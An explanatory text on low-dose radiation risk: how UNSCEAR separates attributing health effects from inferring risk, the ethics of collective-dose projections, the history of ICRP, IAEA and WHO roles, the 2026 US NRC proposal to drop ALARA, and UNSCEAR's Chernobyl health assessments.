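It would be just as hopeless to look for the individual victims. Radiation would have caused about one in 4,000 of the 200,050 cancer deaths, and no test could show which ones.

### Observed, discernible, occurred

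People often treat three statements about such a population as if they meant the same thing.

The statement "no effect was observed" may be true because radiation harmed nobody, but also because the study was too small to detect harm or ended before the cancers appeared, or because nobody looked.

"No effect is discernible" means that any increase would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation with the methods and the number of people available. This is true for the million people before anyone studies them, and it would still be true if all 50 died.

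"No effect occurred" describes what happened to the people. It is true only if the extra millisievert killed nobody, and neither of the other statements is evidence of that.

An increase can also be discernible when the disease is rare. If the 50 extra cases were of a disease that normally affected only 200 people in the million, chance variation would be about 14 cases and the increase would be clear. Whether an effect is discernible therefore depends on both how common the disease is and how many people radiation harms.

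The wording of official statements makes the two easy to confuse. In 2013 the UN Information Service reported the committee's view that anyone was unlikely to be able to attribute future health effects among the Japanese public to the Fukushima accident, which was a statement about what is discernible. *UN approves radiation advice* (2012), from the industry's news service, World Nuclear News, had reported a preliminary finding of "no observable health effects", which a hurried reader could take to mean that nobody would fall ill.

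Some specialists build the ambiguity into their definitions. In *Attributing Health Effects and Inferring Risks at Low Doses*, the radiobiologist Wolfgang-Ulrich Müller reserves "health effect" for something people observe and "health risk" for something they expect. The distinction is useful, but it makes "there were no health effects" true by definition wherever nobody can observe any.

### What the committee decided in 2012

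In 2007 the UN General Assembly asked the committee to clarify the potential harm from chronic low-level exposure of large populations, and to explain when scientists could attribute health effects to radiation. The committee approved its answer in May 2012, and the Assembly welcomed it later that year. UNSCEAR did not publish the full volume until December 2015.

The committee distinguished attribution from inference. Attribution means tracing an actual outcome back to its cause. Inference means drawing conclusions from evidence and reasoning when the answer is uncertain, and in radiation protection it usually concerns a future risk. A projection such as the 50 deaths is an inference.

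The IAEA summarizes what the committee thought scientists could attribute at each level of dose, counting only the dose above natural background.

| Total dose | Who might receive it | What scientists can attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 1 Gy | Victims of severe accidents, radiotherapy patients | Tissue damage in an individual |
| About 0.1 to 1 Gy | Some 100,000 of the recovery workers at Chernobyl | A rise in cancer in a population |
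| About 0.01 to 0.1 Gy | A patient who has several whole-body CT scans | Nothing; they can only infer a risk |
| Below about 0.01 Gy | A patient who has an ordinary X-ray | Nothing; they can only infer a risk |

A doctor can attribute radiation burns or bone marrow failure to a patient's exposure after ruling out other causes. A doctor can't do the same for cancer, because it has many causes and no known marker shows that radiation was responsible. Thyroid cancer in children comes closest to an exception. It is normally so rare, and a child's thyroid so sensitive to radiation, that radiation may be a plausible explanation even for a single case, though never a certain one. The committee also accepted that radiation causes hereditary disease in animals, but said that nobody could yet attribute an increase in human hereditary disease to radiation. This was a marked change from 1958, when genetic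 harm was prominent.

Newer evidence has weakened the case for the boundary at 0.1 gray (100 milligrays). The INWORKS study of nuclear workers found an excess of solid cancers below 50 milligrays, and the European study of children's CT scans found extra blood cancers at 10 to 15 milligrays. Neither result undermines the committee's position on 1 millisievert, a dose at least ten times lower.

The committee's most disputed advice concerns doses of that size. It did not recommend "multiplying very low doses by large numbers of individuals" to estimate the number of cases when the added dose is no higher than natural background. This advice applies to the million people, and would also apply to the leukaemia estimates that the committee's own experts made in 1958 for a year of nuclear tests.

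### The argument and its weak step

The committee's case rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can attribute a harm to radiation without evidence that the harm happened and that radiation caused it.
2. At doses close to natural background, no feasible study can provide this evidence.
3. The figure of 5 per cent per sievert comes from people who received much larger doses, so using it at 1 millisievert depends on an assumption that nobody can test there.
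4. Multiplying the assumed risk by a million people gives a larger number but no more evidence.
5. Readers will mistake "50 deaths" for a count of victims.

The committee concluded that scientists should not present the product as a number of people whom radiation has harmed or will harm. This caution was reasonable because, after Chernobyl, such calculations had produced estimates from a few thousand deaths to nearly a million, and newspapers often reported them as counts of actual deaths.

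The premises about attribution are well supported, but they show only that the figure of 50 deaths is not a finding. It could still be the best available estimate. The committee's advice against calculating it at all depends on the claim that readers would misunderstand it, which concerns communication and has little to do with radiation. Publishing the range of estimates is another remedy, since few readers would mistake such a wide range for a count of actual deaths. If the straight line gives 50 deaths, a threshold gives none, a supralinear curve might give 200, and a hormetic curve might give 50 fewer deaths than usual.

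The standard of proof is also partly a political choice. Bjørn Hofmann argues in *Does low dose ionizing radiation cause cancer?* that causality means different things in science and in policy, and that scientists who mix the two can become moral experts without anyone noticing. A journal may reasonably require proof before it prints that radiation killed somebody. When a government applies the same rule to a decision about a reactor, it places the burden of proof on the people who will receive the dose.

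### Deaths that nobody can detect

The ethical objection is that a death is just as bad when statisticians cannot detect it. *Radiation Protection and Moral Theory* (Sumner and Gilmour, 1995) uses the example of krypton-85, a radioactive gas discharged by the British reprocessing plant at Sellafield. One year's discharges at the authorized limit would give the world's population a collective dose of 123 person-sieverts. The average person would receive 27 nanosieverts, about a hundred-thousandth of a year's natural background, yet the usual calculation projects six deaths. Most of these deaths would be among people who live outside Britain and gain nothing from the plant.

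British officials had argued that the risk to each individual was "vanishingly small". Sumner and Gilmour compared this to a gunman who has vowed to kill one Londoner at random. Each Londoner's risk is one in several million, but everyone agrees that the police should stop him. They also rejected comparing projected deaths with a much larger total, which can make almost any number of deaths look small. A minister had done this by comparing 25 deaths a year from weapons fallout with Britain's 130,000 cancer deaths.

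Parfit (1984) argues more generally, in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if its own share of the harm seems negligible. If the discharges from each of a hundred plants were projected to cause half a death, every operator could call its own discharges trivial, although the projected total would be 50 deaths.

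The reply is that the gunman will certainly kill someone, whereas the krypton may kill nobody. The six deaths come from a model that researchers cannot check at 27 nanosieverts, and if the model is wrong at that dose, the victims do not exist. Sumner and Gilmour made their argument conditional on there being no threshold. A closer comparison would be a gunman whose gun may not be loaded. The police should still disarm him, but nobody should charge him with murder. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit the discharges, but it does not justify saying that the plant has killed six people.

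Sumner and Gilmour expected scientists to settle the matter by finding a genetic signature of radiation in tumours, which would identify victims previously known only as statistics. By 2023 the IAEA still knew of no such marker, and pointed out that a marker could not distinguish artificial radiation from natural background. In the example, the same arithmetic gives about 8,400 cancer deaths from background radiation over a seventy-year life. That number would vary by chance by about 90, enough to hide the extra 50 deaths.

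### Where projections are still useful

The committee recognized that health authorities have to divide up limited money and may need to compare projected numbers of cases to do so. It accepted projections for this purpose, provided that the authorities used the method consistently, took full account of the uncertainties, and treated the cases as notional.

Comparisons work best when every option involves the same kind of exposure, because an error in the risk figure then changes every estimate by the same proportion. Suppose the million people live around a plant. One filter would cut their collective dose from 1,000 to 400 person-sieverts for £10 million, and another would cut it to 350 for £30 million. The cheaper filter would prevent 30 projected deaths and the more expensive one 32.5. If the true risk is half as large, they would prevent 15 and about 16, and the cheaper filter is still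 much better value. Planners at nuclear power stations use collective dose this way to choose between methods for a maintenance job.

An error in the risk figure no longer cancels when the alternative has nothing to do with radiation. Sumner and Gilmour quote a critic who complained that a £500 million treatment plant at Sellafield would prevent only two theoretical deaths a year, and that the money could have gone to schemes of real benefit to the community. They doubt the savings would have been spent that way. Over twenty years, the plant would cost £12.5 million per projected death prevented, excluding running costs. Whether that is too much depends directly on the risk figure. If there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, and these doses fall under it, the whole sum would be wasted.

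A projection can also prompt action that no single diagnosis would. When Lindell ran Sweden's radiation protection institute, it found high levels of radon in homes, some of them built on uranium waste, but had no legal power over building materials. As he told ICRP's interviewer, the institute instead sent out an estimate that each picocurie per litre cut from the average concentration would prevent about 20 lung cancers a year per million people. Broadcasters asked what they were supposed to do with it. Then a newspaper learned of a meeting about the worst houses, and the institute received about a thousand calls a day, some from people who talked of suicide. The government appointed a lawyer to investigate. He at first thought it ridiculous that a home could be dangerous, but changed his mind as he learned more, and Sweden passed laws on building materials.

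## Who assesses the risk and who sets the limits

Bo Lindell's institute could estimate how many people radon would kill, but only Sweden's legislators could restrict the building materials that emitted it. International radiation protection divides these tasks among more bodies. UNSCEAR estimates the risk from a given dose. ICRP, which belongs to no government, uses such estimates to recommend dose limits. The IAEA and partner agencies, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization, turn those recommendations into safety standards, and each state then makes its own law.

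### One limit, from estimate to law

In 1977 UNSCEAR estimated the risk of fatal cancer from low doses at about 1 per cent per sievert. The same year ICRP recommended that workers receive no more than 50 millisieverts a year. It reasoned that most would receive far less, so their jobs would be about as dangerous as those in industries with good safety records. Over the next decade more cancers appeared among the atomic bomb survivors, and researchers recalculated the survivors' doses. UNSCEAR raised its estimate several-fold in 1988, and ICRP adopted a figure of 4 per cent per sievert for workers.

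For someone who works from the age of 18 to 65 and receives the same dose every year, the arithmetic is:

lifetime risk of fatal cancer = annual dose × 47 years × 4 per cent per sievert

| Annual dose | Career dose | Added risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mSv | 0.47 Sv | 1.9% |
| 20 mSv | 0.94 Sv | 3.8% |
| 30 mSv | 1.41 Sv | 5.6% |
| 50 mSv | 2.35 Sv | 9.4% |

ICRP considered these four doses and judged that the highest tolerable career total was about 1 sievert. It therefore recommended a limit of 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year.

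Setting the limits involves the main value judgement. No study of cancer can show that a 3.8 per cent risk is acceptable for a career and 5.6 per cent is not. ICRP's limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, a twentieth of the limit for workers, although radiation does much the same damage to both. The public includes children, and people who live near a plant receive no wage for the risk and may not have agreed to it. UNSCEAR also uses judgement, but about facts, for example when it decides whether to halve its estimate at low doses.

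The IAEA's standards repeat ICRP's limits for workers. They bind the agency's own operations and the states it assists, but other governments can choose whether to adopt them. European Union law generally allows workers 20 millisieverts a year, while the United States still allows 50. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last overhauled its radiation rules in 1991, when it adopted most of ICRP's 1977 advice but rejected ICRP's new, lower limit, citing its own regulatory experience. In 2012 NRC staff proposed working towards a lower limit, but the commissioners refused. In 2016 the NRC dropped a wider update after most commenters doubted that the safety benefits would justify the cost.

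An American worker can therefore legally receive two and a half times the long-run dose that the international standards allow, although American regulators did not reject the risk estimates behind those standards.

### Sievert's plans for a single organisation

Nobody planned this chain as a whole. The sponsors of the 1955 resolution kept protection out of UNSCEAR's mandate, and in the following years several organisations competed for the rest of the work. Rolf Sievert spent much of the 1950s trying to bring it together.

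Radiologists founded ICRP in 1928, with Sievert as its first president, mainly to protect medical staff and patients. In 1950 Sievert wanted ICRP to limit workers' exposure to 0.1 roentgen a week, or roughly 50 millisieverts a year. The American, British and Canadian members had already agreed on 0.3 and in effect outvoted him, although ICRP lowered its limit to about his figure before the end of the decade. Sievert concluded that ICRP was too small and too closely tied to medicine to deal with reactors and fallout.

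In 1953 Rolf Sievert proposed an academy of up to sixty scientists, chosen without regard to nationality, who would promote research and recommend protective measures for every industry. He wanted private donors to pay for most of it because he didn't want to depend on the United Nations. Before the war he had found its predecessor, the League of Nations, slow and inflexible when it tried to organise a conference on measuring radiation. But Swedish donors did not provide the quarter of the budget he had hoped for, and his colleagues turned the plan down at a congress in Copenhagen. In 1956, the year he became chairman of ICRP, he proposed a larger version to the Ford Foundation, with a worldwide network for measuring fallout, but the foundation did not fund it.

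Sievert's plan of April 1958 went furthest. One version would have merged ICRP, its sister commission on radiation units and UNSCEAR into a single UN agency with its own laboratory and monitoring service. The people who estimated the risk would have worked for the organisation that recommended the limits. Sievert wanted ten million dollars to start the agency and about a million a year to run it. Lauriston Taylor, an American physicist who had worked with him since before the war, answered that too many UN bodies were already fighting over radiation protection. He also pointed out that the IAEA had its own plans for laboratories and monitoring.

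Governments were no keener to enlarge UNSCEAR, and they refused to give it operational tasks when the General Assembly debated its first report that December. In 1960, however, Sievert obtained a Ford Foundation grant for ICRP, worth about $70,000 a year for five years. The money kept ICRP independent but was far too little for the organisation he had imagined. The division between assessing risk and setting limits thus resulted in good part from rivalry and lack of money.

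At the top, the two bodies were not even separate. Sievert chaired ICRP from 1956 to 1962 and UNSCEAR from 1958 to 1960.

### The health agency and the atomic agency

The WHO might have taken the lead instead. Its first director-general, the Canadian psychiatrist Brock Chisholm, regarded health as a human right. In 1950 an international congress of radiologists asked the organisation to take up radiation protection, and in 1953 Austria asked it to set exposure rules for workers and the public. A WHO report in January 1954 recommended binding rules to protect whole populations, including people who lived near nuclear installations.

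The American and Belgian members of the WHO's executive board objected. The organisation's constitution allowed it to issue regulations on only five subjects, such as the spread of disease and the safety of medical products, and radiation was not one of them. Chisholm's successor, Marcolino Candau, replied that the WHO could still propose a convention or make recommendations. No convention followed, and in 1957 the IAEA began work under a statute that made it responsible for both spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and setting safety standards.

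The World Health Assembly approved an agreement between the two agencies in May 1959. It recognised the IAEA's primary responsibility for research on atomic energy and its peaceful applications, while preserving the WHO's right to work on all aspects of health. Each agency promised to consult the other before starting a programme in which the other had a substantial interest, and each could keep some information confidential. Critics have long said that the agreement gags the WHO, which the WHO denies. The text requires consultation and gives neither side a veto. But the WHO has many other diseases to deal with, and might well avoid a subject that required negotiations with the IAEA each time.

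Some historians see the outcome as a victory for an American way of thinking about risk. The US Atomic Energy Commission controlled much of the evidence because its experiments were secret. It also trained scientists from many countries, and some of the experts it had trained or employed later advised UN agencies. They brought the idea that contamination was acceptable up to a limit if it came with benefits, which displaced the WHO's idea that people had a right to protection from it.

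The secrecy, the training courses and the American opposition in 1954 all support this account. But it is less clear that the WHO, if put in charge, would have chosen very different limits. A right to health does not translate into a specific dose, and the WHO would also have had to permit X-rays and decide how much exposure a nurse could accept. The Americans also did not always get their way. ICRP moved towards Sievert's lower limit, and UNSCEAR reported publicly in 1958 that even the smallest doses were liable to cause genetic harm. The WHO's approach might have made more difference to the burden of proof, since a right to protection would have required polluters to justify the exposure they caused.

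### Does separation protect the assessor?

The usual argument for separating risk assessment from limit-setting is about governments' incentives. If UNSCEAR set limits, any increase in its risk estimates could force employers to spend money, which would give governments a reason to tell their delegates to resist it. Because UNSCEAR sets no limits, a government can accept an unwelcome estimate and contest the limit elsewhere.

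The history of the worker limit supports this argument. When the estimates rose, the United States rejected ICRP's new limit without needing to discredit UNSCEAR. UNSCEAR's 2025 cancer review, which included unwelcome findings on low doses, also did not itself change any limit. This may be one reason delegates employed in the nuclear sector could approve the review.

The protection is only partial, because governments can foresee how an estimate will affect policy. In 1958, delegates quarrelled over paragraph 54 even though it could not oblige anyone to stop testing. The separation also applies much more to mandates than to people. Lindell and his colleague Dan Beninson both worked for UNSCEAR and later chaired ICRP. Experts who move between the two bodies understand how uncertain the estimates are, which should help ICRP use them sensibly. But someone who has spent years building a system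 of limits may be slow to accept evidence that undermines it.

ICRP also has close contacts with industry. In September 2025, ICRP and the World Nuclear Association, which represents the nuclear industry, held a workshop on the practicality of ICRP's system. Two months later, the nuclear transport organisation WNTI announced in *From Principles to Practice* (2025) that its chief executive had attended ICRP's Committee 4 as a "newly appointed Formal Member". People who have to apply the rules know what they cost, and cost can properly be considered when choosing a limit. It should not affect an estimate of how many people will develop cancer, so such contacts would be more worrying at UNSCEAR.

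The IAEA's position is more awkward because it promotes nuclear technology and also writes safety standards for it. Partner agencies that don't promote the technology co-sponsor the main radiation standards, which limit worker doses more strictly than American law does. Still, the chain separates risk assessment from rule-making more cleanly than it separates rule-making from promotion.

### An order to reconsider the science

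The United States has recently strained the arrangement. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. He told the NRC to reconsider LNT and the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). He also told it to consider "determinate" limits, which in their purest form would make any dose below the limit acceptable without further precautions.

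The order also judged the science, criticising the existing model as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). A government that disliked a rule was therefore trying to change the assessment behind it, which separating risk assessment from limit-setting is supposed to discourage. The NRC was exposed to this pressure because it both judges the evidence and writes the rules for American licensees.

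The NRC's proposal, published in the Federal Register on 15 July 2026, kept LNT. The NRC found no alternative with enough scientific support and "insufficient evidence to refute" the model. It rejected determinate limits for cancer because there is no consensus on a threshold. It also cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. In 2021 the NRC had turned down three petitions to abandon LNT. The petitioners believed that low doses were beneficial and wanted to double the worker limit and raise the public limit to match.

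Other parts of the proposal are less firm. The NRC wants to use "selected aspects" of the linear model and to stop emphasising that it has no threshold. The agency considers it too simple to conclude that even the lowest dose increases cancer risk, because the margin of error at low doses includes zero. The margin does include zero, but it also includes risks higher than the model predicts.

### What would change

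The main change concerns doses below the limit. The NRC would replace ALARA in its regulations with a "graded approach", which would require employers to take stricter precautions as a worker's dose passes certain thresholds. The precautions would be meant to keep the dose from exceeding the limit.

Suppose some extra shielding would cut a worker's dose from 30 to 20 millisieverts a year. Under ALARA, the operator has to install it if the cost is reasonable. Under the proposal, the operator would have to install it only if it were among the measures required at that dose. Over a 47-year career, the shielding would lower the worker's risk of fatal cancer by 1.9 percentage points. If LNT is right, each millisievert avoided reduces the risk by the same amount, whether the dose is above or below the limit.

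The ordinary limits would stay the same, but the NRC would allow more exceptions:

- Workers could exceed certain annual limits if their employers took specified steps and their doses stayed within a limit for several years.
- Licensees could apply for higher limits for the public, case by case.
- A five-year dose assessment would replace the present criteria for reporting unplanned doses above the limits.

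Supporters think the word "reasonably" in ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") is now ignored. The NRC says operators have come to feel that they must use any available means of reducing a dose, however small the benefit, because an inspector might otherwise penalise them. Operators differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and most spend much more than the NRC's own benchmark. The NRC adds that excessive caution could do more harm than the radiation if it discourages nuclear power. Its reasons for urgency include competition in artificial intelligence, which needs a lot of electricity.

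The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors but thinks clearer rules will help companies design small ones faster. Operators could keep their present programmes. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* quotes him as denying that the agency is lowering safety standards.

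Opponents see the change as a serious loss of protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accuses the agency of yielding to political pressure and weakening the rules even as it confirmed the science behind them. Without ALARA, doses could gradually rise towards the limits. The NRC relies on the remaining rules and industry practice to prevent this, but ALARA helped shape that practice, and a new company may not follow it.

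The NRC expects the industry to save about $9.5 million a year, which looks modest, although it could not put a value on every effect. If ALARA has imposed great costs, most of them must be missing from that estimate, perhaps because they come from reactors that nobody built. The opponents' case is also incomplete, because they cannot yet know how strict the graded approach will be in practice. That depends largely on the thresholds in the NRC's guidance.

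### How far the proposal departs from the international bodies

The NRC remains close to UNSCEAR on the science, as UNSCEAR also favours a model without a threshold. It is further from ICRP, which bases protection on three principles: a use of radiation must do more good than harm, doses must stay within limits, and even below those limits they must be as low as reasonably achievable. ICRP calls the third principle optimisation. An early version, "as low as practicable", appeared in the recommendations ICRP published in 1959, when Sievert was its chairman.

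The NRC says it would still honour all three principles, but it would treat compliance with its own rules as evidence of optimisation. It argues that this satisfies the IAEA's standards and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty the United States has joined, although both include ALARA. The argument is hard to accept in full, because optimisation means considering what further precautions would be worth taking, and precautions whose stated purpose is to keep doses below a limit need not lower them any further.

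The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the proposal potentially the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. It is not yet law. Trump's order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish its new rules, and in March officials expected to meet that deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The public comment period closed on 31 August. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, expects the final rule on 17 February 2027. The Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules, has already stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott.

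So far the administration has had more success changing policy than changing the science. It could order an American regulator to reconsider LNT, but it had no such power over UNSCEAR or ICRP. The NRC drew on ICRP's analysis when it explained why it had kept LNT. The administration's one direct means of influencing UNSCEAR is its choice of the American delegates.

### The industry turns to ICRP

ICRP last issued general recommendations in 2007 and is now reviewing its system. On 26 November 2026 the World Nuclear Association called on ICRP, governments and regulators to make protection at very low doses simpler and more proportionate to the risk. The association wants optimisation to consider all risks, not only radiation, and doesn't want LNT to be the only basis for decisions. It also asks for a practical cut-off below which regulators would make no further effort. Its example is slightly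 radioactive material that companies could recycle but must manage as waste at considerable cost.

Most of these requests concern policy, so the association was right to send them to the people who recommend policy. But it also makes a scientific claim, that clear evidence of harm exists only above about 100 millisieverts, whether people receive the dose at once or over a lifetime. UNSCEAR's 2025 review and the INWORKS study of nuclear workers both count against that claim. If ICRP accepted it to justify simpler rules, ICRP would be overriding the scientific assessment instead of using it.

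The association also points out that people accept large differences in natural radiation without worry. COMARE (2025), a British government advisory body, gives the opposing view, which ICRP had already taken in 1977, that variation in a natural risk does not make it acceptable to impose an artificial risk of the same size. COMARE calculates that if an imposed risk is acceptable to the public only between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year, the dose should be around 10 to 100 microsieverts a year. International standards already exempt many sources that give people about 10 microsieverts a year or less, so a cut-off of some kind exists, and the dispute is over how high it should be.

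## The Chernobyl assessments

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during an electrical test. Steam explosions destroyed it, and radioactive material escaped for ten days. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 115,000 people that year and later resettled another 220,000. UNSCEAR had to assess a wide range of doses. Some firemen received enough to kill them within weeks, while people in the rest of Europe would receive an average of about 0.3 millisieverts over twenty years, less than they receive from natural sources in two months.

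### Radiation sickness and the 1988 report

The committee's first report on the accident covered the emergency workers' injuries and the spread of the fallout. For the injuries, it relied on Soviet specialists. *Acute radiation effects in victims of the Chernobyl accident* (Guskova, Barabanova and colleagues, 1988) drew on the patients' clinical records.

About 600 people worked at the site on the first day. Doctors examined 237 for acute radiation sickness, the illness that follows a large dose to the whole body, and confirmed it in 134. *Chernobyl Accident*, by Bennett, Bouville and colleagues, lists the number of patients in each dose range.

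| Whole-body dose | Patients | Deaths within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.1 Gy | 41 | 0 |
| 2.2 to 4.1 Gy | 50 | 1 |
| 4.2 to 6.4 Gy | 22 | 7 |
| 6.5 to 16 Gy | 21 | 20 |

The committee attributed all 28 deaths to radiation and gave more detail in its 2008 assessment, *Health Effects due to Radiation from the Chernobyl Accident* (2011). The skin had received 10 to 30 times the dose to the bone marrow, and burns contributed to at least 19 of the deaths. Surgeons gave 13 patients bone-marrow transplants, but 12 of them died, three partly because the transplant was inappropriate. Two more workers died of injuries unrelated to radiation, which explains the common figure of 30 early deaths. Nobody among the general public developed radiation sickness.

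By 2006 another 19 of the patients had died. The causes included heart attacks, tuberculosis, cirrhosis, an accident and five cancers or blood malignancies. The committee did not attribute most of these deaths to radiation, although it noted an increase in blood malignancies among the survivors.

In 1988 the committee also used measurements from the first year to estimate a collective dose for the Northern Hemisphere of about 600,000 person-sieverts, including doses still to come. *Global impact of the Chernobyl reactor accident*, an American paper from the same year, estimated 930,000 person-gray. The committee later judged that early estimates were generally too high because they relied on cautious assumptions, including some about measures such as keeping contaminated food off the market. Its 2008 figures imply a lifetime total of about 320,000 person-sieverts for Europe's residents, roughly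 half its 1988 estimate for the Northern Hemisphere.

### How thyroid cancer came to be accepted

Iodine-131 reached children mainly through fresh milk, which the Soviet authorities were slow to restrict. In autumn 1986, Soviet specialists projected that the 1.1 million people in the worst-affected areas would develop about 7,500 cases of thyroid cancer, about 1,000 of them in people who were under seven at the time of the accident. The government kept this projection classified until 1989.

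In September 1992 the Belarusian doctors Vasily Kazakov, Evgeny Demidchik and Larisa Astakhova reported in a letter to *Nature* that childhood thyroid cancer in their country had risen from an average of four cases a year in 1986–1989 to 55 in 1991. Many of the children came from Gomel, the region with the heaviest fallout.

Other specialists soon wrote to the journal with doubts. Many people have small thyroid tumours that never make them ill, and doctors in Belarus were now looking for such tumours. The rise had also come after only four years, sooner than most experts expected based on children treated with X-rays. Adults who had swallowed iodine-131 for medical tests had shown little sign of extra thyroid cancer. Nobody yet had reliable dose estimates for the individual Belarusian children.

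Children born too late to receive any iodine-131, which had decayed within months, partly answered the screening objection. A Japanese and Belarusian team screened more than 21,000 schoolchildren in Gomel, all in the same way. They found 31 thyroid cancers among 9,720 children born in the three years or so before the accident, and none among 9,472 born between 1987 and 1989. The exposed children were slightly older when screened, but this could explain only a small part of the difference.

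Case-control studies provided evidence about individuals by comparing the past doses of people who had a disease with those of similar people who did not. A study published in 1998 compared 107 Belarusian children who had cancer with two control groups, one from the general population and one of children who had had the same opportunity for diagnosis. The children with cancer had received higher doses than either group, so more frequent examinations alone could not explain their disease.

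A larger study in 2005, with 276 cases and 1,300 controls in Belarus and Russia, found that risk increased strongly with dose. UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer in Regions Affected by the Chernobyl* (2018) reports an excess relative risk of about 6 to 8 per gray from a case-control study of cases diagnosed between 1992 and 1998. On that estimate, a child who received 1 gray was roughly seven to nine times as likely to develop thyroid cancer as an unexposed child. Research also suggested that a lack of iodine in the diet, common in the region, might have doubled the risk from radiation.

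UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation* (2000) had already reported about 1,800 cases and concluded that radiation was most likely the cause, though it called the high incidence and short delay unusual. This conclusion came eight years after the Belarusian letter. The doctors who raised the alarm had been right, though the doubts were reasonable in 1992.

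### What changed between 2000 and 2008

The 2000 report was the committee's first detailed review of the accident's late effects. Most studies compared average doses with average cancer rates in whole regions, so they could not show whether the people who fell ill had received high doses. Apart from thyroid cancer in people exposed as children, the committee found no evidence of a major effect on public health. It found no increase in leukaemia, even among the recovery workers, whom the Soviet government had sent to clean up the site and bury the reactor.

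The workers' dose records were also poor. Bennett and colleagues point out that organizations had used different dosimeters without checking them against each other. Many recorded doses were round numbers such as 0.1 or 0.2 sievert, and suspiciously many were very close to the official limit.

For its 2008 assessment, the committee extended its dose estimates for Belarus, Russia and Ukraine from five million residents to 98 million.

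| Group | People | Average thyroid dose | Average effective dose, 1986–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery workers | 530,000 | no reliable estimate | 117 mSv |
| Evacuees | 115,000 | 490 mGy | 31 mSv |
| Residents of contaminated areas | 6.4 million | 102 mGy | 9 mSv |
| All residents of Belarus, Ukraine and part of Russia | 98 million | 16 mGy | 1.3 mSv |
| Residents of most other European countries | 500 million | 1.3 mGy | 0.3 mSv |

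Natural background radiation would have given each of these people about 50 millisieverts over the same twenty years. Some doses from the accident were much larger than average. About 150,000 residents of the contaminated areas received more than 50 millisieverts from it, and pre-school children received thyroid doses two to four times the average for their communities.

UNSCEAR also changed its position on leukaemia. Studies of Russian recovery workers now suggested an increase, but the committee considered the evidence "far from conclusive" because the studies were small and the doses uncertain. A 2013 study of 110,645 Ukrainian workers strengthened the case. An American and Ukrainian team identified 137 cases of leukaemia, found that the risk rose with dose, and attributed about 16 per cent of the cases to radiation. The rise seemed to include chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a type most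 specialists had thought radiation did not cause.

The findings on cataracts were more surprising. Eye specialists examined 8,607 Ukrainian recovery workers, most of whom had received less than 0.5 gray. Clouding of the lens became more common as dose rose, and the data did not fit a threshold above 0.7 gray, although specialists had thought the threshold was higher. Most of the changes were too slight to affect vision, and uncertainty about the doses made the estimate less reliable. Still, in 2011 ICRP cut its recommended limit for the lens of a worker's eye from 150 millisieverts a year to an average of 20, partly because of such studies.

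The committee found no convincing increase in other solid cancers in the general population. It noted that the doses were too low for a study to detect the increase that existing risk models predicted.

When the assessment finally came out in February 2011, the UN Information Service's *New Report on Health Effects due to Radiation from the Chernobyl Accident* (2011) described the assessment's main conclusions as "essentially consistent" with earlier ones. That was true overall, but it gave readers little idea of how much the evidence on leukaemia and cataracts had changed.

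### The share of thyroid cancers caused by radiation

Between 1991 and 2005, doctors in Belarus, Ukraine and the four most contaminated Russian regions diagnosed 6,848 thyroid cancers in people who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and 15 of these patients died. By 2015 the total number of cases was 19,233. But thyroid cancer becomes more common with age, and better ultrasound finds smaller tumours, so many of these people would have received the same diagnosis without the accident.

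In its 2018 paper, the committee estimated the share due to radiation with this formula:

attributable share = excess relative risk ÷ (1 + excess relative risk)

The committee took the risk from long-term studies of people whose thyroids technicians had measured in the weeks after the accident. In the Ukrainian study, which followed about 12,500 people, the excess relative risk was 1.9 per gray, and the committee rounded it to 2. Children in the contaminated areas who stayed there had received an average thyroid dose of 0.17 gray:

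2 × 0.17 = 0.34, and 0.34 ÷ 1.34 = 0.25

About a quarter of the cases in this group were therefore due to radiation. For evacuated children, whose average dose was 0.9 gray, the share was about 0.6. The confidence interval for the Ukrainian estimate ran from 0.43 to 6.34 per gray, and that uncertainty alone means the share for those who stayed could be anywhere from 7 to 50 per cent.

If the estimate of a quarter holds for all 19,233 cases, radiation caused about 4,800 of them, with a range from about 1,300 to 9,600. The central figure may be too high because the dose of 0.17 gray applies to contaminated areas, while the total includes cases from all of Belarus and Ukraine, where most children received less. On the other hand, the risk per gray was probably higher in the 1990s. An earlier analysis of cases up to 2001 attributed about 30 per cent of those in Ukraine and 60 per cent of those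 in Belarus to radiation.

A Russian study of 108,166 people exposed as children or adolescents gives a useful check, and shows how much the answer depends on age.

| Age in 1986 | Thyroid cancers, 1991–2013 | Share attributed to radiation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 86 | 60.5% |
| 4 to 9 | 78 | 30% |
| 10 to 17 | 152 | 2.6% |

Together, these shares come to about 79 of the 316 cases, again a quarter.

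Screening greatly increased the number of diagnoses. Participants in the Ukrainian study, who had regular ultrasound examinations, received a diagnosis about thirty times as often as other Ukrainians of the same age. The sceptics of 1992 were therefore right that screening could inflate the numbers. But all the participants were screened, and those with higher doses still had more cancer.

Researchers have looked for a marker that would show which tumours radiation caused. Overactivity of the gene CLIP2 seemed to distinguish these tumours in young patients, but the committee wanted independent confirmation. A 2021 study of 440 thyroid tumours found more signs of broken DNA in patients with higher doses, but no signature unique to radiation.

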